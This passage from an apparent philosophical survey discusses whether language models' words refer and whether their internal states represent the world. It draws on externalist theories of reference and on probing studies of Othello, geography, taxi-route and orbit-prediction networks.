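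Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the contents of a model's states may be alien to us. Training might favour a state that tracks a mixture of weather, season and style of reporting, because the mixture predicts the next word well. That state would have genuine content, but neither "rain" nor "the word 'rain'" would label it accurately.

### Making sense of what a system does

In the 1970s, Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of these in advance. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter could use only the person's behaviour, whereas Lewis's could use every physical fact about him, including what happens in his brain. Both interpreters look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of the person. One rule linking beliefs to desires is, roughly, that a person wants whatever his actions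 would bring about if his beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett later held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it has them.

This approach doesn't require a history of selection, so Swampman can have beliefs as soon as he starts to act purposefully. Likewise, the accidental language model can have beliefs if the trained one can. The difficulty is that different interpretations can fit the same behaviour.

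Suppose a language model reads a report of rain and tells a user to take an umbrella. The model might believe it is raining and want her to stay dry. It might believe the report mentions rain and want to write what a helpful adviser would write. Or it might believe the sun is shining and want her to carry an umbrella she doesn't need. More evidence would soon rule out the last interpretation, but the first two are hard to tell apart.

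Davidson advised interpreters to be charitable, which means preferring interpretations that make most of a person's beliefs true. In the rain example, this favours the interpretation about text. "The report mentions rain" is true on all 180 occasions when the feature fires, but "it is raining" is true on only 108 of them. The same reasoning would imply that people have beliefs mainly about the light reaching their eyes, since those would be true more often than beliefs about cats. So the interpreter also has to consider which interpretation explains the behaviour most simply.

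Suppose the user then says that the rain gauge was empty and the report was for another town, and the model withdraws its advice. On the weather interpretation, the model has stopped believing that it is raining. On the text interpretation, it has predicted that an adviser who read this correction would change her mind. The text interpretation also explains the withdrawal, but it requires the model to work out what an adviser would conclude about the weather. As such cases accumulate, the weather interpretation looks simpler, though no amount of conversation would rule out the text interpretation.

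Sometimes no interpretation fits well. Chalmers describes work from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to visit the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would do both. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

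### The premise that divides the verdicts

Goldstein and Levinstein set out five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share structure with what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five and conclude that there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. They leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires.

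Chalmers groups the main theories under two principles. *Information* principles tie a state's content to what causes the state, and *use* principles tie it to the state's effects. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough. Information works well for perception, as with brain cells that respond to edges, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. Chalmers has developed a theory in which the content of perception depends mostly on something like information, and the content of thought depends mostly on use.

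Chalmers is more hesitant than Goldstein and Levinstein about whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question "tricky". A model's main action is to produce words, and its first goal is to predict them. He thinks that a model can at least represent the structure of the world outside language, and that it arguably inherits meanings from the language it uses.

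None of these philosophers denies that a language model's activations can carry information about the world, or that this information can affect its answers. They disagree about whether getting text right is a suitable kind of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière require training to reward a state for carrying information about the world, so they rely on feedback and make only limited claims for text prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein accept ordinary training as a suitable process of selection and reject the argument that a model can't represent the world because it was trained only to predict the next word. Chalmers also hesitates because of the model's goal, but he doesn't treat a history of selection as a general requirement.

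Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The example supports their case, but it is unusually favourable because the moves so far in an Othello game completely determine the board. A state that records the moves correctly can therefore make the position certain, as Dretske's strict definition requires. Weather reports don't determine the weather, so however well a network predicts them, the word "rain" in the weather example still leaves a 40% chance that the day was dry.

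This makes Coelho Mollo and Millière's caution about text prediction reasonable. An interpreter who agrees with Goldstein and Levinstein can support the label "rain" with probes and interventions on the model, but one who agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière also has to find out whether training included any check against the actual weather.

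## Whether text-trained models inherit reference from human speakers

On the two-relation picture, a word refers to things in the world through an internal model. Many philosophers of language think instead that a word's reference depends on the people who use it, whatever goes on inside any one speaker. If they are right, a language model might use "rain" to refer to rain because it learned the word from people who do. An interpreter who can't find out how developers trained the model might then hope to work out what its words mean without looking inside it.

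### Names, elms and beeches

Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of this kind in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) divides it into three parts.

1. Someone gives a thing a name, for example by pointing at it. Kripke calls this a baptism.
2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on.
3. A speaker further down the chain uses the name and so refers to whatever received it at the start.

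A speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. Someone who has heard only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still refer to Feynman. But Kripke thinks that when she learns the name, she must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker she heard it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Her words "elm" and "beech" refer to different kinds of tree even if nothing in her head distinguishes the two. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which experts can tell the trees apart and other speakers defer to them.

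### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain how he does so, since his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better.

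A language model might learn from the same sentence and then produce it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings it learns from have histories that lead back to Peano, whether or not the model has access to those histories. This is their reply to the sceptic who says that the model has received only strings of symbols, and that nothing in a string determines what it refers to. They think that whether the model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing. They don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

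They also imagine Izzy, a man isolated from birth whose only contact with other people is text on a screen. If he learned to write fluently, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano. This shows that a speaker doesn't need to see or touch what he refers to. The example is less helpful for deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because we naturally assume that Izzy, who writes "Get me out of here!", wants something and means what he writes.

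Kripke's chain is more than a causal history, because each speaker has to intend to preserve the reference. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that models have such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding. Luke's beliefs fit Gödel, but he still refers to someone else, and children refer to things without ever thinking about speech communities. So a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to go along with other people's use, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one.

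Ostertag also argues that history alone can't determine reference. All the water that people have called "water" contained oxygen, so the history of the word also leads back to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. The delivery van raised the same difficulty, since its engine was connected to point 1 just as the city was. But this difficulty mainly concerns how the chain began. If the first speakers somehow settled that "water" referred to the liquid, later speakers could inherit that reference, and perhaps a model could too. The objection about intentions is more serious because it applies to every link in the chain.

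In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald try to explain how a model's words could refer without relying on the model's intentions. They argue that the words can refer even if the model isn't a member of the linguistic community, because it copies them from human text and combines them in ways that depend on whether that text was intelligible. This explanation works less well when a model makes up a name for something new, since there is no earlier use to copy.

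### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They define form as marks, sounds or gestures, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the intention it serves to communicate. That intention concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A and B are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea cable. An octopus learns to imitate the messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't follow them, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she means.

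Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice in such cases, so a system can evidently give useful advice about bears without contact with them. One reason may be that a chatbot learns from a large part of what people have written, far more than the two people's chat that the octopus learned from.

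Bender and Koller also point out that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. This is a real limitation, but many English speakers couldn't pick out an elm, and their word "elm" still refers to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen note that the octopus argument concerns whether a system can learn what its words refer to, while their own question is only whether the words refer. The octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus never finds out what they are.

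Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it could apply to, which might include glass or online-only stamps. They understand, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, meaning lies mainly in how concepts such as *payment*, *letter* and *delivery* relate to one another. Text carries evidence of these relations because people with the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements carry evidence of gravity. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance, but may have other parts.

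The stamp example shows that people don't learn a word by going through everything it refers to. It doesn't show that reference is unimportant, because "this is a stamp" is still false of a raffle ticket. Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. They also say that a person with the right relations can determine what a word refers to, but the four cities example showed that this works only if some of the states already connect to particular things.

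### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what is in speakers' minds. They object first that causal chains suit only names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what starts the chain for "democracy". "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no obvious location. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on examples such as "Peano", "water" and "elm", so their conclusion should be limited to words like these.

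Baggio and Murphy also hold that words never refer, because only people refer, by using words. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same shapes, and the difference is that the reader assumes Luke meant something. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. Even if it wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think we would obviously learn nothing about reference from it. But an externalist can agree, because no causal chain connects those trails to Peano. The example even supports her view, since the two models might be identical inside and differ only in their history.

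Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's statements false. If "Peano" in a computer-generated biography had no connection with Peano, then "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under a reader's interpretation. They suggest that such text is *about* whatever it would have been about if a person had written it, although the model hasn't referred to anything. A fact-checker would therefore look up the same facts about Peano whether or not she thought the model had referred to him.

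### Content from training labels

Cappelen and Dever look for the content of an AI system's outputs in the system's history and surroundings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a low credit score, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the network's output an assessment of credit risk. Cappelen and Dever think she can't find out by examining the network's numbers, just as she couldn't find out why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads.

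Kripke's account doesn't apply directly, because the network never took part in a baptism and has no intention to preserve a reference. Cappelen and Dever propose that its output gets its reference from training instead. Developers compared the network's outputs with cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it to reduce the mismatches. On their view, this process makes the output refer to the property of being high risk.

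What a network's output represents can depend on the details of its training. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three people "high risk" although they repaid their loans. The output might stand for *high risk*, the property she meant to label, or for *high risk or one of these three people*, the property that fits her labels. The penalty for errors can also affect what the output represents. If a borrower is high risk and the network gives this a probability *p*, one common penalty is (1 − *p*)² and another is −log *p*. When *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first rises by less than 2%, from 0.980 to 0.998, while the second rises by half, from 2 to 3 (using logarithms to base 10). The second penalty therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, and networks trained with different penalties may end up tracking slightly different properties.

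Cappelen and Dever choose between such candidates by adapting a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. They prefer whichever account of content lets the system's users gain the most knowledge from it. This makes content depend on what users do with the system, so the outputs of two identical copies of SmartCredit might differ in content if the banks using them had different lending policies. That may be acceptable for a credit score, but it is less useful to an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something, because she wants to know what its states represent whether or not anyone benefits from the answer. Cappelen and Dever apply their method only to outputs and treat internal states that never appear as outputs as a further, harder problem.

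### Six positions

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language technology researchers agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions and adds his own. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations among expressions, from referential semantics, which concerns their relation to the world.

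| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Supporters, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntax only | no | no | Bender and Koller; Searle |
| inference only | yes | no | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy; Rapaport |
| structure | yes | yes, through internal models | Søgaard's earlier work |
| community | yes | yes, through links to speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever |
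| chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| hybrid | yes | yes, through internal models and links to speakers | Søgaard |

Some of these labels are too neat. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, now allow that predicting text may be enough in board games.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model already so good at conversation that training on feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot would refer to anything, which he finds absurd. But people who think history matters to content already accept that identical systems can differ in content, and Søgaard's own hybrid position also gives history a role.

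His argument against relying on the community alone is better. Suppose two models learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates doors with Benny. Both have the same links to speakers, but the first seems to understand the word better. So links to speakers aren't enough for understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because they claim only that the words refer.

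Søgaard thinks reference is more naturally explained by internal models for colour words and by chains of speakers for proper names. He claims to have evidence only for "weak" reference, in which a model's states line up with another representation of the world, such as an image model's. Such agreement between two internal models doesn't yet establish what either of them represents.

### The word and the state behind it

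Søgaard counts a system as having semantics if its words have content, if its internal states do, or if it understands words that do. Treating these conditions as one makes some of the positions look more opposed than they are. Mandelkern and Linzen write about words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with internal states, so both views could be right about the same model.

The formula that combines *M* and *R* gives a sentence's truth condition relative to one system's states. If words get their reference from the community, that condition may not match the sentence's truth condition in English.

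For example, if the mirrored camera system has always had its mirror, its stored positions may be accurate even when it prints "the red box is left of the blue box" and the red box is on the right. An interpreter who used the word "left" to decide what the stored positions represent would report that the system had misplaced the boxes.

A language model could show the same gap. Suppose it writes "elm" where people would, but the state behind the word is equally active for "beech", and no test finds another state that separates the two. Its word "elm" may still refer to elms, as it does for Putnam's speaker, while the state represents at most some broader class of trees. The gap can also arise when the word's reference changes. If a user explains that Elm is her company's payroll program, "Elm" in the model's answer refers to the program, even if the state for trees is still active.

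The interpreter therefore needs separate arguments for the word and the state. To show that the word refers to elms, she can cite its history and the model's continued use of it as other speakers use it, but she must also answer Ostertag's objection about intentions. To show that the state represents elms, she needs evidence of what activates it and what it does, and a theory of content that connects those facts to trees.

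### Images, tools and action

Many current systems can accept images, look things up and carry out tasks. On the community view, a model doesn't need these abilities to refer to Peano, and neither does Izzy. They may matter, though, for words that chains of speakers don't explain, such as "here". A robot has a location that "here" could refer to, although Baggio and Murphy would still ask whether the robot intends to refer to it.

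Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. The octopus in their thought experiment might learn to pick out a coconut if it received photographs with its messages. Piantadosi and Hill's view implies that images would enrich a concept that already had some meaning, by linking the word to what the thing looks like.

Tools make the clearest difference on theories that tie content to information. In the earlier example, it rained on 20% of days, and the word "rain" in a report raised the probability of rain to 0.6. Suppose the model can also consult a rain gauge that is right on 99% of wet days and 99% of dry ones. When the gauge shows rain, the probability is

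(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

A state that follows the gauge therefore carries much more information about the weather than one that follows the word. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this isn't enough, because the state must also exist because training rewarded it for carrying that information. Connecting a gauge to a finished model may improve its answers immediately, but it gives the model's states no new function. The states might acquire one if developers train the model on whether its answers match the gauge.

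Tools also make it harder to say which part of a system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to a planning component or to the whole running system of model, memory and tools. For example, a warehouse system might keep its stock count in a file and read it only when someone asks about a shelf. Until then, an interpreter who searched the language model's activations for "shelf 12 is empty" might find nothing, even though that information was already in the file.

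## Testing whether an internal model tracks the world

An interpreter with a theory of content knows what would connect a state to the world, but she still has to find out whether a particular state has that connection. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and describes an experiment for each. She divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn an input into an activation and the later layers turn the activation into an output. The experiments test whether the activations represent some property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

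| Criterion | Experiment | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | train a probe and try it on new inputs | the probe predicts the property well |
| Use: the network uses that information in its task | remove the information and leave everything else alone | the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property | find an input on which the network fails, and correct the information | the output improves in the expected way |

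### What each experiment involves

A probe's success puts a lower limit on the information in the activations:

information ≥ uncertainty about the property − average loss of the probe.

In the town where it rains on 20% of days, someone who knows only that figure has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the weather on any one day. The best probe that reads only the first rain feature has an average loss of 0.59 bits, using the penalty −log₂ *p*. The feature therefore carries 0.13 bits of information about the weather.

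For the second experiment, Harding considers a model that has to continue "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it relies on information about grammatical number and a researcher removes that information, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switched to the singular "was" instead, its output would have changed without any sign that the information about number was gone. The researcher should also check that probes for other properties, such as tense, give the same readings as before.

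An experimenter doesn't know how the later layers read the activation, and the information she removes for one probe may survive in another form. Harding therefore proposes training several probes that could plausibly resemble the later layers, and requiring that the intervention work on all of them. She presents this as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

The third experiment starts from a failure, such as a model wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb alters the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If she is right, the model should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

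This test depends on the choice of task, because the task determines which outputs count as better. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the dispute over whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpreters. A state can then be wrong for one task and right for another, as in the example where Poland moves its capital. If a researcher corrects the first rain feature on one of the 72 dry days when it fires, the model should get better at answering whether the streets are wet, but probably worse at continuing the report.

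*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, and it rejects the third criterion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example that supports the criterion. A network almost always behaves like a simple circuit that compares two inputs, but occasionally gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network then misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which may help explain the wrong label.

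The third criterion seems hard to give up for the second relation, because only the third experiment looks for a case where the state and the facts disagree. But *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a system misrepresents only if it is wrong by its own standards, and a language model that predicts the next token well isn't. Harding's experiment can't answer this objection, because the researcher decides what the facts are and so sets the standard.

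A study of a network can therefore support three claims: that the information is present in the activations, that the network uses it, and that the state is about the world and not just about text. The first claim is enough for the weakest sense of "representation" that Baker and colleagues distinguish, in which even useless information counts. The third requires more evidence than a successful probe and a successful intervention.

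### Othello

Othello is a good test case because a list of moves leaves out most of what a player needs to know. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player's new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, the whole line flips to the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A list such as "F5, D6, C3" gives the squares the players chose, but a reader has to replay the game to work out the current colours.

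Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

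They then trained non-linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%, the figure Goldstein and Levinstein cite, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, because it can't have learned its answers for those boards from games in its training data.

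Linear probes had error rates above 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the errors came from the choice of labels. Linear probes for "black, white or empty" got at most 75% of squares right. With the labels "mine, yours or empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move, they got up to 99.6% right.

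A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| | Black's turn (*t* = 1) | White's turn (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| mine (*m* = 1) | black | white |
| yours (*m* = −1) | white | black |

Suppose the network stores *m* and *t*. A linear probe for black needs numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that make *am* + *bt* + *c* positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. The totals for the two black cases are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*. These add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. But the totals for the two white cases, *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No linear probe can do this, whereas a non-linear probe can combine *m* and *t* to recover the colour. (Linear probes can still separate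 empty squares from occupied ones, which helps to explain the 75%.)

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task. If we swapped the colour of every disc and the player to move, the legal moves would stay the same, so a network that stores discs this way needs one set of rules instead of two. Nanda and colleagues found that some components of the network attend only to one player's moves. They also found that adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predictions as expected, with 0.10 errors on average.

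An interpreter who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". An interpreter who took the state for "mine" to mean "black" would also have seen errors where there were none. An untouched disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so she would have reported that the network kept getting the disc's colour wrong, even though it was tracking the disc correctly.

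The network doesn't rely only on its internal model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found cases, from about the middle of a game, where the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. These cases became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Altering the internal model late in the game still changed the predictions, which suggests that the network uses several methods together.

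Both studies made accurate states inaccurate and checked that the predictions changed to match. In Harding's third experiment, a researcher would instead start from an illegal prediction, look for a square that the network represented incorrectly, and see whether correcting that representation made the prediction legal.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven almost always predicted a legal next move, but error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when they predicted two moves in a row. With all the available data from games between human players, the two-move error rates were 22% to 37%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

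Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' activations with one another and reported cosine similarities from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probe results. That seems doubtful, because the alignment compares the models with each other and not with the board. The closest match was between versions of BART and Mistral trained on only 20,000 random games, which predicted illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time. Two models' activations can evidently align closely even when both models often predict illegal moves.

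Othello provides good evidence for the first two claims but can't settle the third. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical discs for the network's states to be about, and the "world" is just the position that follows from the moves. Suppose instead that the moves came from a tournament and the scorekeeper recorded one wrongly. The network's internal board would match the score sheet even where the actual discs were different. Only mistakes like this can show whether a state is about the game or about the record of it, and randomly generated move lists contain none.

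### Moods, places and directions

Outside games, it is harder to tell whether a probe has found anything the network worked out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose three conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if a simple probe can recover it from the activations but no comparably simple probe can recover it from the input. It is *emergent* if no comparably simple probe can recover it from the output, because a network whose task is to report an opinion will obviously contain that opinion. It is *causal* if changing it has a predictable effect on some aspect of the output.

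In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a neuron in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at one value or the other made the network write praise or complaints. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this neuron as an example, describing it as a model of the writer's state of mind. But the test compares the neuron with how a person would label the review, and that person sees only the text. If a company pays someone to praise a kettle that he hates, the label and the neuron will probably both be positive. There is good evidence that the network uses the neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neuron tracks the writer's mood or only the tone of the text.

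In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each one's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the best probes accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. Similar probes predicted dates for historical figures, creative works and news headlines. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of a probe's training data, the probe tended to put it in the right direction from other places but at the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the relative arrangement of places came from the model, while the probe had memorised how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

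So the information is present, but it may also be in simple statistics of the training text. Writers mention Lyon more often with Paris than with Perth, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of some geography. They say that more work is needed to show that the models *learned* their maps. Places that are often mentioned together but are far apart on the globe would be a useful test. French Guiana is in South America, but many texts mention it together with France. If a probe placed its towns too close to Europe, that would suggest that the model's states reflect which places are mentioned together. Accurate positions would be better evidence that the states represent geography, but not conclusive, because text also states explicitly where many places are.

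In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used language models' answers, rather than their activations, to test whether they could connect words to a simple world after a few examples. They drew a small grid in text, marked one cell, and gave the model the word for its position, such as "left". Then they showed it a new grid whose answer was a related word, such as "right". For colours, they paired names with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often name directions and colours that the examples had left out.

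GPT-3 might have memorised text that pairs colour names with their codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested it on rotated worlds, in which they rotated every direction or colour by the same amount. "Left" might now refer to a cell at the top, but the relations among the words stayed the same. In another control, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed those relations. GPT-3 did much better in rotated worlds than in random ones, so it was using relations among the words and not just familiar pairs.

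The rotated worlds resemble the mirrored camera. The model could adapt because the examples in the prompt fixed what a few of the words referred to, as outside links did for the four cities. Patel and Pavlick's results are therefore good evidence that a text-trained model has much of the structure it would need for its states to stand for directions in space. But they don't show that its states already did so before the examples, and the grids were also text.

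### Street maps and orbits

A network can contain readable information about a situation and still treat that situation inconsistently. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" and "east". The networks almost always proposed a possible next move, and probes could usually read the taxi's current position.

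But a network may not need a map to pick a possible move. Most crossings in a street grid let a driver continue in several directions, so the network can often guess correctly without knowing where the taxi is. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations in two ways.

1. *Compression*. If two routes lead to the same crossing and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. For example, going one block north and then one east normally leads to the same place as going east and then north.
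2. *Distinction*. If two routes lead to different crossings, the network should accept some continuations after one and not the other. Suppose a driver can go north from either of two crossings, but one of the streets ends after a block. "North" is then possible after both routes, while "north, north" is possible after only one.

Networks trained on the shortest routes did badly on both. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's routes, it included streets that don't exist and that would have had to pass over others. When they forced a detour on only 1% of moves, the proportion of one network's routes that were valid fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys did much better, probably because its training had covered far more of the situations that a wrong turn can lead to. In Othello, too, the network trained on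 random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

These tests examine a network's output, whereas Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what is inside the network. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of stored answers, without containing anything that deserves to be called a model. Conversely, a probe could usually find the taxi's location inside the taxi networks, yet those networks failed as maps. An interpreter relying only on the probe would have expected them to handle a detour.

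In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. If it had worked out the positions from Newton's law, it should have learned quickly to predict the force on a planet:

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*².

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps.

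1. Choose the state that the network might be using, such as the masses and relative positions of the bodies.
2. Give the trained network a small number of examples of a new task whose answers depend only on that state.
3. Let it predict the answers for other cases.
4. Check whether it gives similar answers when the state is the same and different answers when the state differs in a way that matters.

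After this extra training, the network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, but got complicated expressions that bore little resemblance to Newton's law and differed between sets of solar systems. In Othello, networks often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Nanda and colleagues' probes had found the complete board in a similar network, so when a network learns something new, it may not rely on information that a probe can read.

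Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. A network can likewise predict a planet's path by continuing the ellipse, without any state that corresponds to the force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that some changes to the training made transformers fit ellipses well, and that restricting them to the most recent positions led them to develop states that corresponded to forces. The 2025 failure on orbits therefore doesn't reveal a general limit on transformers, but it does show that accurate prediction doesn't establish which features of the world a network tracks.

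### Larger models, cameras and tools

Vafa and colleagues trained the taxi and orbit networks for those experiments, so their results don't show how well a large commercial model knows Manhattan or physics. The methods carry over only partly to such models. Researchers can still alter a state and predict the effect, as when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the number of legs it gave changed. But they can't compare a model's activations with the complete situation behind an ordinary conversation, as they can with an Othello board, because nobody can write that situation down. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most *local* world models in general-purpose systems, which operate only for some kinds of input. If so, a state that tracks the weather in conversations about travel may not track it when the model reads a novel.

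The third claim is harder to test in text-only models because, after training, their activations depend only on the text they receive. If the weather changes but the report doesn't, every activation stays the same, so this kind of experiment can't show whether an internal state is about the weather or about the report. The experiment becomes possible with a system that has a camera or a measuring instrument. Suppose such a system receives both a written report and a reading from a rain gauge.

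| Report | Gauge | State that follows the report | State that follows the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | wet | on | on |
| rain | dry | on | off |
| no rain | wet | off | on |
| no rain | dry | off | off |

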